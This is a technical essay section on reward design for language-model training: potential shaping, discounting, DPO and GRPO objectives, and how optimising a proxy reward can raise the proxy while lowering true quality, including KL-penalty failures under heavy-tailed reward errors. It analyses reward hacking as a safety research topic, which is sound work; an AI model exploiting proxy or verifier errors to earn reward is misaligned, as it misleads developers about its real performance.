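Process rewards, which score the intermediate steps of a solution, show the practical difference. Suppose an estimator puts the chance of success at 0.3 for the bare prompt, 0.6 after one step and 0.5 after two, and a verifier then gives the answer a score of 1. If developers use the estimates as a potential, each step earns the change in the estimate, so the two steps earn 0.3 and −0.1, and finishing earns $1-0.5=0.5$. The total is 0.7, which is the verifier's score minus the prompt's 0.3. Any overestimate at one step is subtracted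 from the next reward, so even a poor estimator cannot change the ranking of responses. If developers instead use the estimates directly as rewards, the response earns $0.6+0.5+1=2.1$, and the model can earn more by adding steps.

Redistribution over next states can change the rewards for different next states, as long as their average stays the same. For example, a fair coin game that pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails has the same average payout as one that pays 5 for either. In text, each token leads to only one next state, so redistribution can't change the reward. It can when a tool or a user replies at random, because several next states are then possible.

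Skalse and colleagues show that if data determine a reward only up to redistribution, the learned reward can be almost arbitrary wherever a new environment has different transitions. Pure text generation avoids this problem because appending a token always works the same way. But training data still don't constrain the rewards for prompts that never appear in them.

### Discounting changes the reward

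With a discount factor $\gamma$, a score $R$ on a response of $T$ tokens is worth $\gamma^{T-1}R$, so discounted training on $R$ is the same as undiscounted training on a different reward. This can change which response is better. With $\gamma=0.99$, a 100-token response that scores 1 is worth 0.37, while a 50-token response that scores 0.9 is worth 0.55. When scores are negative, discounting favors longer responses, because extra tokens shrink the penalty.

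Developers who want shorter responses can explicitly include length in the reward. According to *SmartThinker* (2026), most GRPO-based methods for efficient reasoning use a fixed formula that combines accuracy and length. Adding length to the reward also changes the ranking of policies, but the designer chooses how much accuracy to give up for each token saved.

For agents that act over many turns, *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) discounts future value from one turn to the next, but uses a discount factor of 1 for the token-level baseline within a turn. A successful agent therefore loses value by taking more turns, but not by writing longer messages.

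### Which changes preserve what

From here on, $R(x,y)$ can denote the total reward of a response, however a designer spreads it over the tokens. The table follows from the definitions. The last column shows how each row applies to an example in which the scores of three answers to one prompt change from 0, 0.4 and 1 to 0, 0.6 and 1.

| What stays the same | Changes to $R(x,y)$ that preserve it | Survives 0.4 → 0.6? |
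|---|---|---|
| Ranking of all policies | $a\,R(x,y)+b(x)$, with one $a>0$ shared by all prompts | No |
| Set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same top-scoring responses on each prompt | Yes |
| KL-penalised optimum at a fixed $\beta$ | $R(x,y)+b(x)$ | No |
| Preference probabilities within a prompt | $R(x,y)+b(x)$ | No |
| Best-of-n | Any strictly increasing function, which may differ between prompts | Yes |
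| GRPO's normalised scores | $a(x)\,R(x,y)+b(x)$, with $a(x)>0$ | No |

Adding $b(x)$ does not change the ranking of policies because the response probabilities for each prompt sum to one. The scale $a$ has to be the same for every prompt. Otherwise, the two rewards could rank two policies differently when one policy does better on some prompts and worse on others. The earlier noisy verifier, with mean scores of 0.9 for correct responses and 0.2 for wrong ones, is equivalent to a perfect verifier with $a=0.7$ and $b=0.2$, as long as the gap of 0.7 is the same on every prompt.

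Skalse and colleagues left the ranking of policies to future work, but they solved a closely related problem, the ranking of lotteries over whole episodes. The only changes to the reward that preserve this ranking are multiplying it by a positive number and adding a single constant shared by all starting states. The constant cannot vary between prompts because one lottery can make a prompt more likely than another lottery does. A policy does not affect which prompts arrive, so adding a separate constant for each prompt leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

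Suppose the reference policy makes the three answers equally likely and $\beta=1$. Raising the middle score lowers the best answer's probability under the KL-penalised optimum from 52% to 49%. Best-of-4 picks the best answer 80% of the time in both cases, since it uses only the order of the scores. Doubling all three scores would also change the KL-penalised optimum, in the same way as halving $\beta$.

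The result in the row on optimal policies assumes that training can reach any policy. If a network cannot reach an optimal policy, two rewards with the same optimal policies can have different best policies among those it can reach. Rewards that rank all policies the same way also rank any subset of them the same way, so the guarantee for those rewards still holds for real networks.

### Preference data and DPO

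When a reward model learns from pairwise comparisons, the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(R(x,y)-R(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change the differences between those rewards, so comparing the responses cannot identify the constant. This does no harm under a KL penalty, because the constant does not change the optimal policy either.

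Noise in the comparisons helps identify the reward. If people always chose the better response, even unlimited data would reveal only the order of the responses, which is enough for best-of-n but not for the KL-penalised optimum. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often people disagree about two responses also reveals the size of the gap between their rewards. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

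Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on such comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the tilting formula for the KL-penalised optimum and solves it for the reward:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the preference probability, leaving a loss that contains only the policy and the reference. In DPO, two rewards are equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt, and each equivalence class has exactly one optimal policy.

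In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) extended this to tokens. They call two token-level rewards equivalent if they differ by $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ for some potential $\Phi$. Taken literally, that definition makes all rewards on text equivalent, by the "banana" argument. Their main theorem avoids the problem because it requires values to be zero at finished responses. If the potential must also be zero there, the token-level class allows the same response totals as the original DPO class, but also lets reward move between tokens.

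The theorem selects one reward from each class, and that reward gives each token $\beta\log\big(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\big)$. In the two-token example, suppose the reference policy is uniform, AA gets a reward of 1, the other responses get 0, and $\beta=1$. At the optimum, a first token of A receives 0.263, and a second A after it receives 0.380. The total is 0.643 for AA and −0.357 for each of the other three responses. Every total is 0.357 below the original reward, as the theory requires, but the first token now gets some of the credit.

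Rafailov and colleagues looked for this kind of credit in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They changed a summary of a job offer to give the wrong salary and seniority level. The token rewards changed noticeably at both errors and hardly at all elsewhere, though the evidence is only a few hand-picked examples. The comparisons used in training contain no judgements of individual tokens, so the credit comes from which reward in the class is chosen. Under that reward, a token scores well if it improves the reference policy's prospects of a high total.

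### Group normalisation in GRPO

In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), GRPO's normalised score for the $i$-th of $N$ responses to a prompt is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)+\epsilon},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group mean and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes a response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

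Subtracting the mean is harmless in the basic case. Because the mean includes the response's own score, subtracting it multiplies the average update by $(N-1)/N$, but this factor is the same for every prompt and a slightly higher learning rate cancels it. But Han and Hu find that subtracting the group mean generally leaves a bias when training corrects for old samples token by token and limits the size of the correction. They remove the bias by also centring the gradient terms at each prefix.

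Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. For 0/1 rewards and a pass rate $p$, the standard deviation in a large group is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The update for the prompt is then

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this and conclude that GRPO in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, instead of the average pass rate $p$. In this idealised case, a prompt with a pass rate of 1% or 99% gets five times the weight of a prompt at 50%. The effect is weaker when groups are small, because most groups for a 1% prompt then contain no correct response and give no update. By their formula for finite groups, with $\epsilon$ close to zero and eight responses per group, the 1% prompt gets only about 1.4 times the weight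 of the 50% prompt.

On a single prompt, maximising $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ is the same as maximising $p$. With several prompts, the two can conflict. Suppose a policy change raises the pass rate on one prompt from 90% to 100% and lowers it on another from 50% to 25%. The average pass rate falls from 70% to 62.5%, but the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ rises from 2.03 to 2.09. So even with a perfect verifier, GRPO's implied objective can be higher for a policy that gets fewer answers right. Davis and Recht note that a sufficiently flexible model would reach 100% on every prompt under either objective. They find no reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain pass rate, though they expect the best choice to depend on the task.

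Other algorithms maximise other objectives. Sampling until there are enough correct answers, and training only on those, maximises the average of $\log p$, which gives even more weight to prompts the model rarely solves. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives an objective close to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Normalisation also cancels deliberate scaling. If developers double the reward on important prompts, the standard deviation doubles too and the update hardly changes. To give those prompts more influence, they would need to sample them more often or weight them separately. When $\epsilon$ is tiny, a group with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 produces as large an update as a group with scores of 0 and 1, even if the difference of 0.01 is an artefact of the grader.

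### What a reward on text can express

Some tasks cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for each of three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (complete records of states and actions). They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward or establish that none exists.

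Some of these limits don't apply to text. The state contains the whole history, so a Markov reward can give each finished response its own score and thus express any ranking of responses to a prompt. That ranking can depend on the reasoning as well as the answer, if the grader reads the reasoning.

Rewards cannot express every ranking of policies. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a counterexample from the earlier work in which two policies differ only in what they would do in a state that neither reaches. They behave identically, so no reward can rank one above the other. A reward on text therefore cannot favour a policy for what it would have written after a prefix that it never writes.

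A more practical limit appears when a goal links several prompts. Suppose two prompts phrase the same question differently, the possible answers are A and B, and the developers want only consistency. Both consistent policies, AA and BB, should have a higher return than either inconsistent one, AB or BA. But if each response is scored separately, the returns of AA and BB add up to the same total as those of AB and BA, so AA and BB cannot each have a higher return than both AB and BA. To reward consistency, a grader would have to see the two responses together.

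Another option is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that multidimensional rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the two phrasings, suppose one reward gives 1 for answering A to the first and −1 for answering A to the second, and the other reward does the reverse. Among deterministic policies, only the consistent ones get a non-negative return on both rewards.

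A single reward also cannot favour variety by itself, as Korbak and colleagues' point about top-scoring responses implies. With a KL penalty, any distribution $q$ is the optimum for the reward $R(x,y)=\beta\log\big(q(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, provided that $q$ and the reference policy give positive probability to the same responses.

### Same optimum, different training

Equivalent rewards agree on which policies are better, but shaping can still help a learner find those policies sooner. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for some algorithms, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with the potential added to its value estimates.

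The placement of reward can affect a language model's training even when the total stays the same. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models with PPO, spreading a reward model's score over the tokens of a response in proportion to the attention the reward model gave each one. When GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, the average reward during training was 8.32 with this method and 7.21 with the whole score at the end. On single-turn dialogue the averages were 6.55 and 5.78, but on summarisation they were almost equal. Training with the whole score at the end also became unstable as responses grew longer, whereas simply dividing the score equally among the tokens kept it stable.

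Their argument that the method is safe needs a correction. They rely on the shaping theorem, but the potential in their proof ends at the full score instead of zero, so their first formula doubles the return. This doesn't change the optimum when there is no KL penalty, but it halves the effective penalty when there is one. Their second formula takes a weighted average of the spread-out reward and the terminal reward, which leaves the total unchanged.

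Dividing the score among tokens creates another problem, because each token's share depends on how the whole response turns out. PPO credits a token only with rewards from that point on, which is correct when earlier rewards depend only on earlier text. But if 100 tokens share the score equally and the last token decides whether the answer is right, that token affects the whole score and gets credit for only 1% of it. Shaping with a true potential, which depends only on the prefix, changes the noise in the policy gradient but not its average, whereas equal totals alone do not guarantee that the average stays the same.

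Rewards that are not equivalent can also move training in the same direction. A reward for correct answers differs from a reward for correct reasoning, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, GRPO on answers alone makes correct reasoning more likely. The key assumption is that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 30% of responses use correct reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 20% of the time. GRPO's normalised scores then average about 1.0 for correct reasoning and −0.4 for flawed reasoning. But this result is about the average over all flawed reasoning, and a particular flawed method that always reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one.

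## What happens to the true reward as optimisation increases

Developers usually worry that the true return will rise with the proxy return for a while and then fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why this happens in general MDPs and proposes a rule for stopping optimisation before the true return falls. The geometric explanation carries over easily to rewards on finished text, but the stopping rule does not.

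### Paths through a polytope

The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a flat-faced solid in many dimensions, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward defines a direction, and maximising the reward means moving as far as possible in that direction within the polytope. Any part of the reward at right angles to the polytope adds the same amount to every policy's return. Karwowski and colleagues remove that part from both the true reward and the proxy by projection, then measure the angle between what remains of each. The two rewards rank all policies identically at an angle of zero and in opposite orders at 180 degrees.

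Suppose training follows steepest ascent, moving in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest per unit of distance. From a starting point inside the solid, the path runs straight along the projected proxy. The true return rises too if the angle between the projected proxy and the projected true reward is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, where some action's probability is zero, it must turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true return. The proxy gain per unit of distance never increases after a bend, so as the path bends again it can turn further from the proxy's direction, which makes a fall in the true return more possible. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow such a path roughly, though they don't prove it.

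The stopping rule needs an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops before the first step for which

$$\frac{\tilde J(\pi_{i+1})-\tilde J(\pi_i)}{\lVert d^{\pi_{i+1}}-d^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin\theta\;\lVert M\tilde R\rVert,$$

where $M\tilde R$ is the projected proxy. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance, and $\lVert M\tilde R\rVert$ is the largest value it could take. Karwowski and colleagues prove that when the inequality holds, the step would lower the return under at least one reward within $\theta$ of the proxy, and that otherwise it lowers the return under none of them. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round.) If the path has diminishing proxy gains, as steepest ascent does, the rule also picks the point on it with the best worst-case true return.

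### How often the true return fell

To see how common the rise and fall is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments of four kinds: grids, grids with a cliff, random transition tables and trees. In each, they drew two random rewards, called one the true reward, and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy at increasing strength. The true return rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. Proxies at a wider angle to the true reward tended to have bigger drops (a correlation of 0.29). Whether transitions were deterministic made almost no difference (0.03), so the fact that appending a token to text is deterministic is no reason to expect text generation to be exempt.

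The trees are less like text than their name suggests, because half of the leaves send the agent back to the root instead of ending the episode, and the rewards include penalties at inner nodes. The 19.3% figure also depends on the mix of environments and on randomly drawn rewards, so it isn't an estimate for any language model.

The stopping rule prevented the drop every time, but it also gave up some of the true reward. The average loss ranged from 10% in the random environments to 44% in the cliff environments, and was about 20% in the trees. Among runs that did have a drop, a fitted line suggests that stopping early was better on balance only if the drop was more than about a fifth of the full range of true returns. The rule loses reward because it guards against every reward within the angle, though only one of them is the true one.

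### One prompt and four responses

For a single prompt, we can treat each whole response as one action. The polytope is then the set of all probability distributions over responses, with one corner per response. Projection subtracts a reward's unweighted average over all responses. Steepest ascent on the proxy from a uniform distribution changes each remaining response's probability at a rate equal to its proxy reward minus the unweighted average proxy reward of the remaining responses. A response drops out when its probability reaches zero. The true return therefore rises exactly when the true reward and the proxy have a positive covariance over the remaining responses, with each response weighted equally.

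In this example, four responses have proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards 0, 1, 2 and 0. The proxy matches the true reward for the first three and overstates it by 3 for the last. The table follows steepest ascent from the uniform policy.

| Point on the path | Response probabilities | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| First response drops out | 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 | 2.33 | 0.83 |
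| Second response drops out | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| End | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3.00 | 0 |

The covariance is slightly positive at the start because the worthless first response loses probability fastest. Once that response is gone, further proxy gains come from moving probability from the second response to the fourth, which lowers the true reward.

Here, someone who knew the angle between the rewards and followed the stopping rule would stop at 0.83, the highest true reward on the path. The angle is 82 degrees, so the threshold is 99% of the largest possible proxy gain per unit of distance. The first stretch achieves 100% and the next only 63%, so the rule stops after the first.

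### Gibberish in the angle

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. In the coordinates just used, the cosine of the projected angle is the correlation between the two rewards over all these strings, with every string weighted equally. The rewards' values on readable text hardly affect this correlation unless each reward gives all the gibberish the same score.

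Even then it distorts the angle. Suppose we add to the four responses an enormous number of gibberish strings that both rewards score at 0, and the starting policy is uniform over the original four and never writes the gibberish. The model's behaviour and the scores of its responses are unchanged, but the angle falls from 82 to 53 degrees, because the two rewards now share a large component in scoring the four responses higher on average than gibberish. The stopping rule gets worse. Its threshold is now 80% of the largest possible gain, but the best available step achieves only 60%, since most of the proxy's length comes from the contrast with strings that the model never writes. Training therefore stops before the first step, with a true return of 0.75.

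If the reward model instead scores gibberish erratically, the angle approaches 90 degrees however accurate the model is on readable text. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that unrelated rewards are usually at about this angle, since almost all reward functions are close to orthogonal. At 90 degrees the rule stops training at the first bend. If training starts from a uniform distribution over all strings, each string's probability at that bend is proportional to how far its proxy score exceeds the lowest one. If the average string scores a tenth of the way from the lowest score to the highest, no string is more than ten times as likely as it was at the start, and the policy still writes gibberish. A trained language model already gives most strings almost no probability, so if training starts from one, the path reaches a boundary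 almost immediately and the rule ends training there.

Even when the angle is tiny, maximising the proxy can still reduce the true return to zero. Suppose there are a million possible responses, half with a true reward of 1 and half with 0, and the proxy matches the true reward except that it gives one worthless response a score of 2. The angle is only 0.23 degrees, but maximising the proxy leads to that one response and a true return of zero. If developers knew the angle exactly, the stopping rule would halt training when the true return was almost 1, but if they believed the angle was at most 0.1 degrees, the rule would let training continue until it reached the worthless response.

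The projected angle belongs to a family of reward distances introduced in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023). *STARC* proves that if a policy change does not lower the return under one reward, it lowers the return under the other by at most a constant times the distance times the full range of returns under that other reward. It also proves a matching lower limit on the worst possible loss, so the worst case is small if and only if the distance is small. This is a strong result for a fixed environment, but the constant depends on the environment. The example of the single bad response shows that for the angle the constant must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of strings, which makes the bound useless for ordinary text.

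In small random environments, STARC distances predicted losses better than earlier measures. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards, a standard STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.78 for EPIC, an older distance that also ignores potential shaping. Distances were harder to estimate from samples. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself as 0.90, although the true distance is zero. Their estimate for the reward and its exact negative was 1.71. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, which was the aim, but a stopping rule needs the actual distance.

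### Counting tokens instead of responses

Karwowski and colleagues define the angle on the occupancy measure of the original MDP, which for text has an entry for each token after each prefix. Without discounting, each entry is the probability that the response begins with that prefix and token, which is a sum of response probabilities. The polytope of occupancy measures is therefore a stretched version of the polytope of response probabilities. Its corners are the same policies with the same returns, but its distances, angles and direction of steepest ascent are different.

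Changing to token coordinates can reverse the forecast. Let the four responses be AA, AB, BA and BB, in increasing order of proxy reward. The angle between the rewards is then 94 degrees instead of 82, and steepest ascent from the uniform policy lowers the true return immediately, from 0.75 to 0.70 by the first bend in its path. Moving probability from BA to BB changes only the last token, so it covers less distance than a move that also changes the first token. Steepest ascent favours such short moves, and this one shifts probability from the best response under the true reward to a worthless one.

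The distortion is severe when the vocabulary is large. For responses of a fixed length, we can split the score into the parts that each successive token determines. In the squared length of the projected reward, the last token's part counts in full, while the part determined $k$ tokens earlier is divided by $1+V+\dots+V^k$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second-last token's part counts about a hundred-thousandth as much as the last token's. The angle then mostly reflects how the last token of a random string affects its score. This makes it a poor measure of proxy quality, and it also depends on how text is split into tokens.

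### The slope under exponential tilting

Exponential tilting avoids these problems because it weights responses by their probabilities. The experiments by Karwowski and colleagues come close to it, because one of their two training methods adds a bonus for the randomness (entropy) of each action. For text without discounting, the entropies of the token choices add up to the entropy of the whole response. That method would therefore tilt a uniform distribution over strings, whereas language-model training tilts a reference policy.

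For a fixed prompt, write $\lambda=1/\beta$ for the strength of the tilt, $\tilde R$ for the proxy and $\pi_\lambda$ for the tilted policy. Then $\log\pi_\lambda(y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\lambda\tilde R(y)-\log Z_\lambda$, which we can differentiate with respect to $\lambda$. The derivative of $\log Z_\lambda$ is the average proxy reward under $\pi_\lambda$, so

$$\frac{d\pi_\lambda(y)}{d\lambda}=\pi_\lambda(y)\Big(\tilde R(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\tilde R]\Big).$$

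Multiplying by the true reward $R(y)$ and adding over responses gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[R]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(R,\tilde R).$$

The slope of the true return is the covariance of the true reward $R$ and the proxy reward $\tilde R$ over responses sampled from the current policy. The slope of the proxy return is the variance of $\tilde R$, so the proxy return never falls. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) applies the same identity to tilted distributions of inputs. Wherever the covariance between the proxy and the true reward is zero or negative, more tilting raises the proxy while the true value stalls or declines.

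With the four responses and a uniform reference policy, the true return under tilting starts at 0.75, peaks at 0.76 when $\lambda$ is about 0.16, and falls to 0.56 at $\lambda=1$. The peak is much lower than the 0.83 reached by steepest ascent, because tilting never eliminates the worthless first response and shifts probability to the equally worthless fourth response more quickly than steepest ascent does. At $\lambda=1$ the proxy return is 2.49. Steepest ascent has a true return of 0.75 at the same proxy return, so the proxy return alone doesn't show how much optimisation has lowered the true return. Best-of-n follows another path, with true returns of 0.81, 0.70 and 0.57 for $n=2$, 3 and 4.

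The covariance suggests a more practical stopping rule than the angle does, because strings that the model never writes don't affect it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) develops such a rule for methods that sample several responses and select among them by proxy score. For a soft version of best-of-n, which picks at random with a bias towards high scores, the best setting is where the covariance reaches zero. The paper's algorithm searches for that point, or its equivalent for other methods, using only a batch of responses. Developers need both proxy and true scores for that batch, and the true scores might come from a stronger model that is too expensive to use throughout.

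Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that would make the search easy, but it is too general. It says that for a wide class of methods, including tilting and best-of-n, and for any bounded true reward, the true return either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Suppose four responses have proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and their reference probabilities are in the proportions $1 : e^{-3} : e^{-12} : e^{-27}$. As the tilt grows, the policy concentrates on each response in turn. The true return is 0.05 with no tilt, 0.91 at $\lambda=6$, 0.09 at $\lambda=12$ and 0.95 at $\lambda=18$, so it changes direction at least twice.

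The proof is flawed because it applies a theorem about sign changes, which requires a fixed function, to a function that varies with the strength of optimisation. The conclusion still holds if the average true reward at each proxy score rises up to some score and falls beyond it. This may describe many reward models, which are reliable at ordinary scores and misleading at very high ones, but it is an assumption about the proxy. Without it, a developer who sees the true return begin to fall can't be sure that it has passed its highest point.

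### Pass-or-fail rewards on one prompt

When a verifier gives only two scores, exact tilting on a single prompt cannot make the true reward rise and then fall. Tilting multiplies the probability of every accepted response by one factor and every rejected response by another, so the relative odds within each group don't change. Li and colleagues call this a filter, and point out that the same holds for any update that multiplies each response's probability by a factor depending only on its reward.

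Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts, $a$ the average true reward of accepted responses and $b$ the average for rejected ones. Only $p$ changes with $\lambda$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[R]=p\,a+(1-p)\,b,\qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[R]=p(1-p)(a-b).$$

The sign of $a-b$ doesn't change as optimisation increases, so the true return moves in only one direction. It rises towards $a$ if the reference policy's accepted responses are better on average than its rejected ones, and falls towards $a$ if they are worse. Accepted errors limit how high the return can go but don't reverse its direction. For example, if the verifier accepts 10% of the reference policy's responses, 30% of those are correct, and all rejected responses are wrong, tilting raises accuracy from 3% towards 30%.

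As the tilt grows very strong, the policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on acceptance. The total gain in true return is then the covariance of the two rewards under the reference policy, divided by the initial pass rate. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves the corresponding formula for a single action in a general MDP, with advantages (how much an action beats the policy's average) in place of rewards. For a 0/1 proxy on one prompt, a sample from the reference policy is therefore enough to predict the direction and final size of the change. This does not hold with three or more proxy levels, as in most rubrics, because the mix of responses above any given score keeps changing.

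The change in true reward also depends on the path the optimiser takes. Suppose the reference policy gives a half-right response with probability 0.4, a fully right one with probability 0.5 and a wrong one with probability 0.1. Their true rewards are 0.6, 1 and 0, but the verifier accepts only the half-right response. Tilting reduces the probabilities of the two rejected responses in proportion, so their average true reward stays at 0.83 and the true return falls steadily from 0.74 to 0.6. Steepest ascent takes equal amounts of probability from each, so the wrong response reaches zero first, and the true return rises to 0.76 before falling to 0.6.

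### Several prompts

With several prompts, the average true reward can rise and then fall even under exact tilting, because the tilt shifts the answers to some prompts sooner than others. Suppose two questions are equally common. On the first, the verifier is perfect and the reference policy is right half the time. On the second, the answer key is wrong. The reference policy gives the right answer 80% of the time, which the verifier rejects, and matches the mistaken key 1% of the time. A moderate tilt brings accuracy on the first question close to 100% while the mistaken answer to the second is still rare, so average accuracy rises from 65% to a peak of 82% at $\lambda\approx2.4$. With a stronger tilt, the mistaken answer becomes the most likely one on the second question, and average accuracy falls towards 50%.

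Average accuracy can't fall if the verifier accepts every correct answer. Rejected responses are then all wrong, so $b=0$ on every prompt and no prompt's accuracy falls. A weaker condition is enough: on each prompt, the reference policy's accepted responses must be correct at least as often as its rejected ones. A mistaken answer key breaks this condition, and so does a parser that rejects right answers in an unusual format while accepting wrong ones in the expected format.

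Even when accuracy only rises, errors can make up a growing share of the responses the verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts half of the responses to an easy question, all of them correct, and 5% of the responses to a hard one, half of them wrong. Errors are at first 4.5% of all accepted responses. As the tilt grows, the hard question contributes more of the accepted responses, and the share of errors climbs towards 25% while average accuracy rises from 26% towards 75%. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, exact filtering alone would raise this pooled share by 5.7 percentage points without changing the mix of accepted responses on any single problem. They therefore measure the share separately for each prompt, where any change means that training has left the exact path. Gradient training usually does leave it, and Moya and colleagues derive a condition under which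 accuracy can then fall even if the verifier accepts every correct answer.

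## Extreme reward errors and the limits of a KL penalty

The proxies in the examples so far had small ranges, so no single response could earn vastly more than the rest. A learned reward model outputs an unrestricted number, so it might give a rare, useless response an enormous score. Developers use a KL penalty to keep the policy away from such responses, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail. Their main theorem applies directly to text because it assumes deterministic transitions and a return that depends only on the final state, which here is the finished response. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, $\tilde R=R+X$, and show that whether the penalty works depends largely on how often extreme values occur.

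### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability $\bar F(t)$ of a value above $t$, for large $t$. A distribution is heavy-tailed if $e^{at}\bar F(t)\to\infty$ for every $a>0$, so its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws are heavy-tailed. If the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$, one score in a million exceeds 1,000. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Under an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the chance of a score above 1,000 is $e^{-1000}$.

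Theorem 1 of the paper concerns score distributions alone. Given any heavy-tailed distribution $Q$ with a finite mean, there is another distribution $P$ whose mean is as high as one likes and whose KL divergence from $Q$ is as small as one likes. To build it, choose a high threshold $t$, raise the total probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$ for some constant $c$, and scale down the rest. The added probability lands on scores above $t$, so the mean rises by at least about $c$. The cost is roughly

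$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\approx\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

Under a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the cost goes to zero as $t$ increases.

The table works this out for $c=1$, with the $1/t^2$ power law (mean 2) and the exponential distribution (mean 1).

| Threshold $t$ | Power law: added to mean | Power law: KL | Exponential: added to mean | Exponential: KL |
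|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.96 | 0.036 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.0059 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 0.000013 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the power law, moving a probability of 1/1000 onto scores above 1,000 doubles the mean with a KL divergence of about 0.006 nats (units based on natural logarithms). A higher threshold gives the same gain with even less divergence. For the exponential distribution, extreme scores are so rare that the divergence needed for this gain stays near one nat as the threshold rises.

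Theorem 2 covers light tails. If the KL divergence is bounded, so is the mean, and the gain goes to zero as the KL divergence does. A standard inequality shows why. For any $\lambda>0$ and score $S$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[S]-\mathbb{E}_Q[S]\;\le\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{\lambda(S-\mathbb{E}_Q[S])}\big]\Big).$$

The last term is finite for small enough $\lambda$ if the tail is light, but if the tail is heavy it is infinite for every $\lambda$ and the inequality gives no limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a sharper version for sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For these rewards, the gain is at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread.

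These limits apply only to increases in the true return. If the true reward has a heavy lower tail because a few responses are disastrous, Theorem 1 applies to its negative. A policy could then greatly lower the true return with almost no KL divergence.

### From scores to responses

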